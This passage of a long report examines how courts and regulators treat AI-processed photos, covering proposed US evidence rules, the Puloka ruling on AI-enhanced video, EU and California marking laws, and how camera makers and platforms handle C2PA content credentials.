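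They could also help the challenger. The draft defines generative AI as a system that imitates its input data to create "derived synthetic content", and a diffusion model that redraws a distant number plate fits that definition. The rule does not mention intent to deceive. A defendant could therefore offer the Pixel's "Edited with AI tools" label as evidence that AI had fabricated part of the photo, even though the passer-by had only zoomed in. If a judge accepted that, the photo would probably still be admitted if the prosecutor claimed only that it showed the van leaving, but it might be excluded if the prosecutor claimed that it showed the plate accurately.

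The committee has asked for views on whether the rule should cover all AI or only generative AI. Under the wider version, someone could challenge an ordinary photo because the phone used a learned noise filter, although they would still need evidence that the filter had fabricated something.

Another worry is that jurors who hear enough about deepfakes will stop believing any picture, which benefits liars. The committee thinks existing rules can deal with that. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. A court might likewise exclude a general demonstration of a phone adding false craters to a photo of the moon in a trial involving a photo of a van.

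### Would a phone camera fall under Rule 707?

Proposed Rule 707 deals with evidence openly presented as machine output. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party can avoid those requirements by having a lay person print out a program's answer. The version the committee published in 2025 would have applied them to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have governed the same evidence from a human witness. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

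A phone photo is machine-generated. It is also hard to call a phone a simple instrument when it runs a dozen processing steps, some of them learned models. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, objected that "machine-generated" also covers technologies that do not use AI. Taken alone, the phrase would cover a film camera with an automatic shutter.

Most photos fall outside the testing requirement because it depends on a comparison with a human witness, and anyone who saw a white van can say so without being an expert. The committee's examples of evidence that needs testing are facial recognition and a program that compares works of art. Neither draft rule mentions cameras.

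The number plate is the difficult case. If a human analyst studied a smudge a few pixels wide and testified that the third character was an A, based on how letters on plates usually look, a judge would treat that as expert testimony and examine the analyst's method. A generative zoom model makes a similar inference and presents it as a picture, so there is a reasonable argument that Rule 707 should apply when the redrawn letter is in dispute. The counterargument is that the prosecutor is offering a photograph, not an opinion, and judges have long admitted photographs without expert help. When someone uses software to enhance a recording afterwards, as in *Washington v. Puloka*, lawyers can at least question that person about it. The owner of a phone usually knows nothing about its zoom model.

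Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested a narrower phrase, "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her phrase would draw the line for phone cameras in roughly the right place, because it seems to cover a letter that a model has chosen from several possibilities but not a merged photo of a wall.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover products of "artificial intelligence", defined as machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans set. A learned noise filter predicts pixel values, so the definition could easily include phone cameras. The revised text also drops the exemption for simple instruments, so only the comparison with expert testimony would still exclude ordinary photos.

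If a court applied the revised rule to a zoomed plate, the missing sensor data would finally count against the proponent. Under the committee's note, judges are to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The note also mentions independent testing and validation in circumstances similar to the case. A phone that has discarded its burst cannot repeat the calculation, and camera makers have not published how often their zoom models alter letters. The proponent would ordinarily need an expert to fill these gaps and would have to notify the other side before trial.

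### Drafts on hold

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began studying AI in 2023. It approved the proposed Rule 707 for publication in May 2025, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 until 16 February 2026. The proposal received two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda for the committee's 7 May 2026 meeting. One witness told the committee that a search of case law up to January 2026 had found no attempt to offer a generative model's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied, in effect, that AI evidence was already reaching criminal trials without experts. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant.

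Draft Rule 901(c) was never released for comment. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee wanted a text it could use quickly if deepfakes became a problem in court. In a survey by the judiciary's research centre, 15 of the 931 judges who responded (1.6 per cent) had dealt with a challenge over deepfake evidence, a count that IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also gives. The figure is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out any deepfakes that passed unnoticed.

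At its May meeting the committee took no action on either draft. In its report to its parent body, which met in early June, it recommended none and noted that the revised Rule 707 would need a new round of public comment if it went forward. Both drafts went instead to a symposium of technologists and lawyers at the autumn meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) listed for 15 October. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, asked that the symposium consider whether a jury can properly test AI evidence without an expert to cross-examine. OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish what is genuine.

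The committee does not appear to have announced a formal decision on either draft since then. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid disagreement over the burden on litigants and how to define AI. Even if the committee changed its mind quickly, a rule would not follow soon, because an amendment has to pass the parent committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

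## Washington v. Puloka: AI enhancement after recording

While the federal drafts are pending, the leading American ruling on AI-enhanced pictures comes from a state trial court. In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough of King County, Washington, refused to let the jury in a triple murder trial see a phone video that the defence had enhanced with commercial AI software. The judge could compare the enhanced version with the source video, which was already in evidence. Courts usually have no source version for comparison when a phone enhances a picture before saving it.

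### A ten-second video and two experts

In 2021 Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people outside a sports bar in Des Moines, a city near Seattle. He argued that he had tried to calm a fight, fired in self-defence and hit two bystanders by accident. A witness filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone and first shared the clip on Snapchat, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*.

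The defence gave the clip to Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, who found it blurred, low in resolution and blocky at the edges. He enlarged and sharpened it with Topaz Video AI, then processed it further in Adobe Premiere Pro. He acknowledged having no forensic training. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, he did not know which videos Topaz Labs had used to train its models or whether the models were generative, and he agreed that the algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

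The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for defendants. CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka* summarises his testimony that Topaz had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16 and changed the shapes and colours of objects from the source.

Fredericks also objected that the enhanced version had lost the traces of compression. Compressed video stores only some frames as complete pictures, and software predicts the rest from nearby frames. An analyst who knows which frames are complete and which are predicted can judge whether a dark patch beside a hand was new in a frame or carried over from an earlier one. The blocky edges that Racherbaeumer wanted to remove were probably among these traces.

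### Where added pixels come from

Accepted forensic methods can also produce the sixteenfold increase in pixels, so the increase alone doesn't discredit the enhancement. Enlarging a picture four times on each side produces 16 pixels for every one in the source, so any method has to supply the other 15. The important difference is how each method chooses their values.

Fredericks named three methods that analysts have used for decades. Nearest neighbour copies each pixel into a block, here 4 by 4. The result looks coarse, but anyone can recover the source exactly by taking one pixel from each block. Bilinear interpolation fills the gap between neighbouring pixels with evenly spaced values, so pixels of 100 and 180 get 120, 140 and 160 between them.

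Bicubic interpolation fits a curve through four pixels in a row. If they read 100, 180, 180 and 180, the point halfway between the second and third is

(−100 + 9 × 180 + 9 × 180 − 180) / 16 = 185

No pixel in the source was that bright, so even an approved method can produce a value the camera never recorded. Another common version of the formula gives 187.5. But an opposing expert who knows which version the examiner used can repeat the calculation, which depends only on those four pixels. Topaz's values also depended on its training videos, which neither expert had seen.

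A Wisconsin court had faced a cruder version of this dispute in November 2021, at the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three people, two of them fatally, during unrest in Kenosha. A prosecutor wanted to enlarge a video on an iPad by pinching to zoom. The defence objected that Apple's software would use artificial intelligence to add things to the picture. Judge Bruce Schroeder told the prosecution to find an expert who could show that it would not. The prosecution could not do so at short notice, so the jury watched the video without the zoom. The next day an analyst from the state crime laboratory explained how he had enlarged a still from a video with forensic software, and the judge allowed the enlarged still.

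The defence was right that zooming adds pixels, because the screen has more of them than the enlarged part of the video. That alone is a poor reason to exclude a picture, since the laboratory's still had added pixels too. An ordinary zoom during playback probably uses a simple formula like the ones above, but nobody in the courtroom could confirm that on the spot, whereas somebody could explain the laboratory's still.

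### The reasons for exclusion

Washington courts test new scientific methods under *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector. The party offering the evidence must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method.

The ruling in *Puloka* depended heavily on which community had to accept the tool. Filmmakers use Topaz widely, but the judge held that the relevant specialists were forensic video analysts, as Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains. That seems right, because filmmakers want the edge of a hand to look smooth, while forensic analysts have to say whether the camera recorded that edge. The judge found that forensic analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence had offered no appellate decision or publication approving such evidence.

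The video also failed Washington's counterparts to federal Rules 702 and 403, which deal with expert evidence and unfair prejudice. Judge McCullough wrote that the enhancement "uses opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", which Resch quotes in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defence lawyers. McCullough also expected a "trial within a trial" about the software.

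Excluding the enhanced version did fairly little harm to the defence, because both sides still had the source video and a second defence expert could base his testimony on it. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole in June.

The ruling binds no other court, and the defence's evidence was thin. The judge would have faced a harder decision if the defence had offered an analyst with forensic training, a log of the settings and measured error rates. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 that lawyers should use AI enhancement as a visual aid, like a reconstruction of an accident. An expert could then illustrate a theory without presenting the picture as a recording.

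The ruling was also not based on a general dislike of processed video. Fredericks had worked on video in an earlier California assault case, and the trial court admitted the result. The appeal court found the defendant had waived any objection under the state's version of *Frye*, according to Advocate's *Video-tracking evidence is admissible in California*.

Federal courts and many states apply the broader test from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case, instead of *Frye*. Judges ask whether anyone can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern it and whether specialists accept it. Resch argues that generative video enlargement does badly on all five questions. He also suggests confronting experts with the proof by Cohen and colleagues that perfect realism at least doubles the unavoidable uncertainty. His advice is for defendants facing a prosecutor's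 enhanced video, although in *Puloka* the court excluded the defendant's own exhibit.

As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published American decision approving generative-AI-enhanced video as trial evidence. Juries may have seen such video anyway. The United States has no readily available database of video exhibits, according to a report from the University of Colorado Boulder, so unchallenged exhibits are hard to find later.

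Enhancement can also influence a case even if the jury never sees the enhanced image. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, warns about investigators who sharpen a face with generative AI before running a facial recognition search. The software can add "artificial pixel information", and NIST reports no known research on how widely investigators sharpen faces this way.

### The examiner's rules

Fredericks relied partly on the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members come from law enforcement agencies and other organisations that examine digital evidence. The group had warned that an examiner may struggle to identify and repeat the steps machine-learning software takes to enlarge a picture.

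SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* allow any processing of an image if the examiner preserves the original and works on a copy, records the steps well enough for a comparably trained person to follow them and extract comparable information, and presents the result as a processed image. The examiner, or someone else who knows the technique, should be able to testify about the processing.

SWGDE also cautions in the guidelines that too much noise reduction can remove relevant detail, and that strong sharpening may leave a picture that no longer represents the whole scene accurately, though it can still help with small details. It notes that blur removal cannot replace information that is completely lost.

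SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) treats repeatability and notes made at the time as most important, and points out that a hash can verify a copy but not the scene it shows. It also advises examining a series of images where possible, because a skilled forger can alter a single image without being detected.

Keeping the source also makes it possible to test the enhanced picture by shrinking it back to its old size and comparing the two. Suppose the software replaces one source pixel with a value of 120 with four pixels reading 240, 240, 0 and 0, which looks like a dark stroke on the right. These average 120, so they match the source. But 0, 0, 240 and 240, with the stroke on the left, would also match, as would four pixels of 120 with no stroke at all. The comparison can't establish which version is correct, but it shows the jury that the stroke's position is a guess.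 If the average were 90, the software would have changed something the camera recorded.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) has similar manuals for European laboratories, one on image and video enhancement from 2018 and another on image authentication from 2021. Both predate Google's generative zoom. No title in SWGDE's *Current Documents*, a list running to July 2026, refers to computational photography. The closest are a 2024 guide to phone photography for comparing images and *Technical Aspects of Digital Cameras*, from August 2025.

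### The same operation inside the phone

SWGDE acknowledges in its guidelines that creating an image inside a digital camera already "involves a significant degree of image processing", but it defines the original as the first instance in which a device records the image onto any media. For a phone photo, that will in practice be the saved file, since the burst exists only in temporary memory. An examiner who runs a noise filter on that file therefore needs to keep a log and preserve the original, but neither is needed if the phone ran the same filter before saving.

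The table applies SWGDE's conditions to a number plate enlarged by an examiner and by a phone.

| Condition | Examiner enlarges a saved photo | Phone enlarges during capture |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | The saved file stays as it was, and a hash can confirm this | The phone normally discards the sensor data |
| Record the steps | Notes give the program, version and settings | The maker knows the steps, but the file carries a general label at most |
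| Present the result as processed | The exhibit sits beside its source | The result appears as the photo, on some phones with a label such as "Edited with AI tools" |
| Have someone who can explain it | The examiner can testify | The owner usually knows nothing about the model |

Crime Scene Investigator Network's *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement* assumes the first condition, that somebody has preserved the original. Without the original, nobody could repeat the phone's processing, even with a perfect log of it.

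A photo that the phone itself has altered also falls outside the categories lawyers use. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, distinguish acknowledged evidence, which both sides know an AI produced or altered, as in *Puloka*, from unacknowledged evidence, which one side calls genuine and the other calls AI-generated. The judge examines whether the tool works if the evidence is acknowledged, and whether the item is authentic if it is not. If a phone's zoom has redrawn a letter, neither side may know there is anything to dispute. Grossman and Grimm would require a party offering acknowledged AI evidence to describe the software and its training data and to show that the results are valid and reliable in that instance, none of which a phone's owner could do.

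### How far the judge's reasons reach

Most of McCullough's objections to Topaz also apply to a generative zoom model. The zoom model's training data are private, and forensic analysts have not generally accepted it. At 100x, the Pixel 10 Pro's model may have to generate about 400 pixels from each input pixel, compared with 16 for Topaz. Outsiders cannot repeat the result of either program, but with Topaz they at least had the input to try it on, which the phone does not keep.

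The best argument for treating the phone's processing differently from later AI enhancement starts with the source video, which the judge allowed. The iPhone had demosaiced and compressed it, and Snapchat had probably compressed it again. Apple's processing is also proprietary, and the witness who recorded the video could hardly have explained it. If opaque processing were enough to exclude a picture, the judge would have had to exclude the source video too. Amped Software's *Computational Photography Is the Biggest Upcoming Authentication Challenge* (2016) had already pointed out that software calculates the vast majority of pixels in any digital photo from neighbouring ones.

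On this reading, *Puloka* is about a party replacing a recording with a later version made for trial. Someone who enhances evidence knows what the case needs and can try several settings and keep the most helpful result, whereas a phone processes the picture before there is a case. When the judge excluded the enhanced video, the jury still had the source recording, but excluding a phone's only photo of an event would leave the jury with no picture.

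This argument is convincing for ordinary photos, and no sensible court would use *Puloka* to exclude a merged picture of a street. It is much weaker when the phone has redrawn a letter. If an R becomes an A, the A is wrong even though no one meant to change it. Without the source, a juror is in a worse position than the *Puloka* jury would have been, because the juror can't tell from the photo that the letter was a guess. As with the white van, the outcome should depend on what the photo is meant to prove.

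Some phones avoid the missing-source problem by keeping both versions. The Pixel saves the unenhanced zoom picture beside the generated one, so a court that has both can use the earlier picture, as McCullough did. A court has a similar choice with Apple's stored negative if the owner turned on the mode in advance and the file hasn't expired.

### Testing the phone when the source is gone

Even if nobody can check a particular photo, an examiner can measure how often that kind of phone gets letters wrong. The examiner would photograph plates with known numbers, using the same phone model, software version and zoom, at a similar distance and in similar light, and count the errors. This would supply the error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*, without access to the maker's code.

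Suppose the examiner photographs 200 plates of seven characters each, and the phone gets 70 of the 1,400 characters wrong, an accuracy of 95 per cent per character. If the errors are independent, the chance of a completely correct plate is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. Accuracy would probably be lower for blurred shots and higher for sharp ones, so the test pictures would need to resemble the disputed one closely.

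The examiner would also have to know which software the phone was running. In 2025, a California judge used such information in a civil case over fabricated exhibits. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) describes the case. A video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Judge Kolakowski noted that Apple's generative features were not available until iOS 18 and needed at least an iPhone 15 Pro, and she rejected a plaintiff's attempt to blame someone else for the video.

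The judge expressly assumed that the metadata was true, but anyone can edit ordinary metadata. A Pixel's credential would be harder to fake, but it names the device only as "Pixel camera", so an examiner could not tell from it which phone to test.

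## How EU and Californian law separate processing from alteration

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have tried to settle, in advance of any dispute, how much AI can change a picture before its maker has to disclose the change. Both exempt routine editing, but they wrote the exemptions with finished pictures in mind, so the rules are hard to apply to a phone that processes a photo before saving it.

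### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name. If a system generates or manipulates images, audio, video or text, its provider must mark the output in a machine-readable format and give people a way to detect the mark. The article exempts systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, systems that only assist with standard editing, and systems that do not substantially alter the input data or its meaning.

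The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially affects the content's meaning, style or intent. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

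The Commission's examples of exempt edits include noise reduction, lightening, sharpening, small colour corrections and red-eye removal. They also include some edits that add a lot to the image, such as colouring a black-and-white photo and "pixel filling for aspect ratio adaptation or enhanced clarity". Providers must mark face replacements, extreme lightening that changes a picture's message, and composites that change how people or events appear.

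None of these examples concerns a phone camera. The only one about processing inside an imaging device covers image reconstruction in medical equipment, which the Commission exempts. The Commission also excludes recordings of the physical world by AI-enabled sensors, and mentions smart meters and vehicle GPS. A photo also records the physical world, but the exclusion covers only data that AI has not generated or manipulated, and it is unclear whether a photo meets that condition when the phone runs learned models.

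Both editing exceptions also depend on there being something to edit before the AI system starts work. On a phone, that could be the sensor data or the merged frame just before a generative model redraws it, and the European Commission does not choose between them. The exception for minor alterations refers to input data "provided by the deployer", meaning someone who uses an AI system for more than private purposes. Read literally, it would cover a press photographer's phone but not a tourist's, which is very unlikely to be the intention.

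The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Systems already on the market, which would include the zoom model in Google's Pixel 10 Pro, had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July but kept the August date. It also bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Under the ban, changing the contrast, brightness or background of an existing intimate image does not count as manipulating it, but exposing more of the body does. A regulator can check for that by comparing two pictures, so this line between processing and alteration is easier to apply than one that depends on whether an edit has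 changed a picture's meaning, which is a much more open question.

The Commission has also published a Code of Practice, which sets out voluntary practical steps for complying with the Act (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, press release, 10 June 2026). Companies that sign the Code can rely on it to show that their marking is adequate. The Commission refers providers to the Guidelines to determine which edits need a mark.

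A camera maker that has to mark a photo probably cannot rely on metadata alone. Under the Guidelines, a mark should withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible. The Commission accepts weaker metadata marks only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car. Phone photos are made for sharing, and the Pixel's Content Credential is easy to remove. Providers may include provenance records in their solution but do not have to keep a full history of the file.

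### California's rules for AI systems, platforms and cameras

California also regulated AI output first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), the California AI Transparency Act, required makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the systems created, and to offer a free tool for detecting it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms and camera makers.

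Two more laws changed the Act on 30 September 2026. One of them, Senate Bill 1000, took effect immediately. The text published by CalMatters (2026) removes the million-user threshold, which matters for cameras because an AI model that runs on only one kind of phone might never have reached a million users. The law also extends the hidden disclosure to content that a generative system has altered, "except by minor modification".

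Minor modifications are changes to brightness, contrast or colour, as well as sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, converting the file format, and "denoising and removal of background noise in audio". This list is part of the law, unlike the Commission's examples, and the exemption applies whether or not the change affects the picture's meaning.

The disclosure must identify the provider and the AI system, give the time and a unique identifier, and record whether the system created or altered the content. As far as is technically feasible, it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations would come to about $1.8 million if a court counted one a day.

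The duty on camera makers starts on 1 January 2028 and covers devices first produced for sale in California from that date, which seems to mean new models. By default, the device must record its manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date at which it created or altered the content, though the owner can choose whether it does so. Makers need to comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body.

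This is a modest requirement, because Assembly Bill 853 does not make the camera keep its sensor data, list its processing steps or sign anything. Most cameras already write the maker, the model and the time into ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit, and on a literal reading that might be enough to comply. The camera section has no equivalent of the requirement that AI disclosures be hard to remove. An earlier version of the bill would have made manufacturers open "secure hardware-based provenance capture" to other companies' apps, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

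C2PA's standard seems the most likely way to comply, but the phones that sign images today would need changes. The Pixel's credential does not include a device version number, and Apple's reference images use Apple's own format and are off by default.

The duties on platforms start sooner, on 1 January 2027. They apply to social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Assembly Bill 2713, the other law of 30 September, rewrote these duties (its text is also in the CalMatters database). A platform must look for provenance data, tell users whether the data identify a picture as captured by a device or as generated or "substantially altered" by generative AI, and let them inspect the data. Where technically feasible, it must not knowingly strip the data or a digital signature. Platforms can ignore formats that do not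 work with widely adopted standards, and Apple's format is probably one of these at present.

Even with the ban on stripping, a signature may no longer be valid after the platform compresses the picture, and the law does not require the platform to add a new one.

### Four operations under both laws

The table compares the duty to mark under Article 50(2) with California's duty to include a hidden disclosure.

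| Operation | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Merging frames | No duty without AI; unclear if a learned model does the merging | No duty unless the model is generative |
| Brightening a night scene | Exempt, unless it is extreme and changes the meaning | Exempt, however large the change; unclear if the model adds detail |
| Generative zoom | Not mentioned; a duty is likely where it changes the meaning | Unclear, because "scaling" is exempt |
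| Removing a passer-by | Duty if the removal changes the meaning and substance | Duty if a generative system does it |

**Merging frames.** Averaging frames with a fixed formula is not AI, so neither law applies. If a learned model merges the frames, a provider in the EU could argue that the model is only reducing noise. But the Commission requires a mark on composites that change how people or events appear. If AI helps combine the two pictures in the Pixel's Add Me feature, Google probably has to mark the result in the EU, although its app labels such group portraits "Edited with non-AI tools". California would require the disclosure only if the AI was generative.

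Suppose a phone makes an unlit road look well lit, and the owner sends the photo to an insurer to show how easily a driver could have seen a pedestrian. Under EU law, this might count as extreme lightening that changes the picture's meaning. But the mark has to go on before anyone uses the photo, and the phone has no way to detect at capture that the brightness of the road will matter. Under Californian law, a change of brightness is minor whatever the photo is for.

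Night modes also remove noise, and California's wording on this is ambiguous. The words "in audio" may apply only to background noise or to denoising as well. If they apply to both, a generative noise filter for photos is not exempt. It is also unclear whether the exemption for brightness and colour changes covers a brightening model that adds something, like the one that filled a blank sky with cloud shapes. Almost every edit changes the brightness or colour of some pixels, so the exemption makes sense only if it is limited to adjusting what is already in the picture.

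Generative zoom is the hardest case in both places. In the EU, a phone maker could point to the exemptions for sharpening and for filling in pixels for clarity. But standard editing does not include generating new content, and a model that turns an R on a number plate into an A has changed the plate number. Redrawing the leaves on a distant tree probably does not change the picture's meaning. The maker cannot easily tell which photos contain a wrong letter, so it is safest to mark every zoomed picture, as Google already does in its credentials.

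In California, the maker could argue that zoom is scaling, which the law lists as a minor modification. The opposing argument is that scaling means making a picture larger, and that redrawing a letter is a separate alteration. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, because the first would exempt one of the camera functions most likely to invent detail. The text supports either reading, and the law has no test for whether an edit changes a picture's meaning, which would decide between them.

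**Removing a passer-by.** California's list of minor modifications does not include removing an object, so a generative eraser must add a disclosure however small the passer-by is in the photo. The Commission's draft Guidelines were similarly strict and did not exempt object removal, according to the law firm Covington. The final version requires a mark only if the removal "changes meaning and substance of the content". Erasing the ladder from the shopkeeper's photo would therefore need a mark, while erasing a litter bin from a holiday photo with the same software might not.

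The duty to mark falls on the company that makes the eraser. A separate EU rule requires people who use AI professionally to visibly label deepfakes, but it does not apply to someone tidying up private holiday photos.

### Marking AI output and recording a capture

The chairs of the EU working group on marking described the European rules as "aligned" with California's, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. That is fair for the duty to mark, but the exceptions differ. California's fixed list is easier for an engineer to apply, because a phone can record that it changed the brightness but cannot judge whether the change matters. However, a harmful change can pass as a listed one. The European test is closer to what viewers care about, but a company has to guess how regulators will apply it to millions of pictures.

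Checking an edit under the European test also requires two versions of the image, one from before the AI processed it and one from after. The Pixel saves both after a generative zoom. For phones that keep only the finished photo, a regulator would have to test the camera on signs with known text.

The larger difference is that EU law creates no positive record for camera photos, so it doesn't solve the problem with one-sided labelling that Google's engineers raised. California's camera rule will help from 2028, at least for photos that keep their disclosure.

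The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) predicted that Assembly Bill 853 and the 2024 Act would together let people classify content on a large scale as "either authentic or artificial". A phone with generative zoom does not fit that scheme. If generative zoom counts as more than scaling, a photo taken with it on a 2028 phone would need to disclose both that a camera captured it and that generative AI altered it. A platform would then have to decide whether a photo with one wrong letter is "substantially altered", which the Act does not define.

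## Who signs, keeps and shows credentials

California's rules for platforms help only with pictures that arrive with a credential. For a viewer to benefit, the camera has to sign the photo, the signature has to stay in the file on its way to a website, the website has to show it, and the viewer has to read it. Researchers and journalists tested some of these steps in 2025 and 2026, mostly with AI-generated pictures.

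### Which devices sign

According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme by 14 May 2026, less than a year after it opened. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and applicants had to queue. The total is a poor guide to how many cameras sign images, because the programme also covers software that only reads credentials and counts each product once, however many are sold. Makers can also use the standard without joining the programme.

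| Device | What it signs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every photo from its camera app | None |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro | Photos taken in Reference Image mode, in Apple's own format | The owner must choose the mode first |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Pictures edited with Samsung's AI tools | Ordinary photos get no credential |
| Ten Sony Alpha and Cinema Line cameras | Still photos | Paid annual licence |
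| Several Leica cameras | Photos | Built in |
| Canon | Photos for news organisations, since May 2026 | Not a consumer service |
| Nikon Z6 III | Nothing since September 2025 | Service suspended |

Signing is not optional on the Pixel, according to a slide by Bray (2025). Samsung instead labels photos edited with AI: a company representative told PetaPixel that a photo altered with the Generative Edit tool gets a line of text about AI content and an icon that opens its edit history. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) objected that untouched photos get nothing. When the Galaxy S25 launched, owners could see the history only in Samsung's Gallery app, according to Android Authority's *The Galaxy S25 is leading the pack with tracking AI-powered image edits* (2025). Samsung sells far more phones than Google, so its phones leave many more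 ordinary photos unsigned than Pixels sign.

Sony has offered signing to news organisations since 2023. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that the company opened the service, Camera Verify, to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. The signing licence costs $24.99 a year. Sharing the results also requires a Camera Verify plan, which supplies credits for issuing web reports. The free plan gives one credit a month, with 30 extra in the first month. The basic plan gives 30 a month for $7.99, and the advanced plan gives 100 for $19.99. A photographer on the basic plan would pay $120.87 a year before tax, including the licence.

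Sony's report shows a client that a compatible Sony camera took the photo, and when. It also summarizes the edits and names who issued the report. Sony lets photographers choose most of what the report shows, so they can describe their editing without handing over the unedited picture.

Claims that a company supports C2PA need checking. *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (Wondrasek, 2026), a March post on a software company's blog, lists Fujifilm and Panasonic among the makers with "C2PA-capable" products. Nine months later, Stout wrote that both companies backed the standard but had not yet released a solution.

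### What platforms do with an upload

Large websites recompress most of what people upload, and a credential rarely survives. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its Content Credentials recorded the use of generative AI. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any warning, "Altered or synthetic content", inside a description that they had to open. One clip is too few to estimate an error rate. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

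Over three weeks in 2025, the investigative publication Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to count how many would be labelled as AI. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33 per cent). Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the audit in 2026 with more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether an item got a label depended partly on the device used to upload it. The generators were also partly at fault, since Meta's did not seem to attach credentials at all.

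In the most recent test, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded output from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. All of it carried standard machine-readable marks. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of the uploads and commonly stripped the marks afterwards. So a platform can read a mark and add its own label, but leave viewers no mark to check themselves.

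Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts on politically or socially sensitive subjects, and experts examined 500 of them. Only 33 per cent of the deepfakes they found had a platform label, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The rate may be lower because someone who posts a deepfake can use a tool that adds no marks or remove the marks first.

None of these audits used signed camera photos, and there are reasons to expect such photos to do worse. Meta says it searches C2PA and IPTC data for "AI generated" information, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). That search would skip an ordinary Pixel photo, whose credential records no use of AI, but it might flag one taken with generative zoom. A platform that searches only for this information could use a credential to warn viewers about a photo, but not to vouch for it. Andy Parsons of Adobe,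 who helped build C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read the data for internal purposes without displaying it.

News publishers have more reason than most to keep credentials, but Wondrasek cites a Reuters Institute estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of news images and videos have them. Tools for keeping credentials do exist. For example, since February 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers files for many websites, has let site owners preserve credentials when it resizes their pictures.

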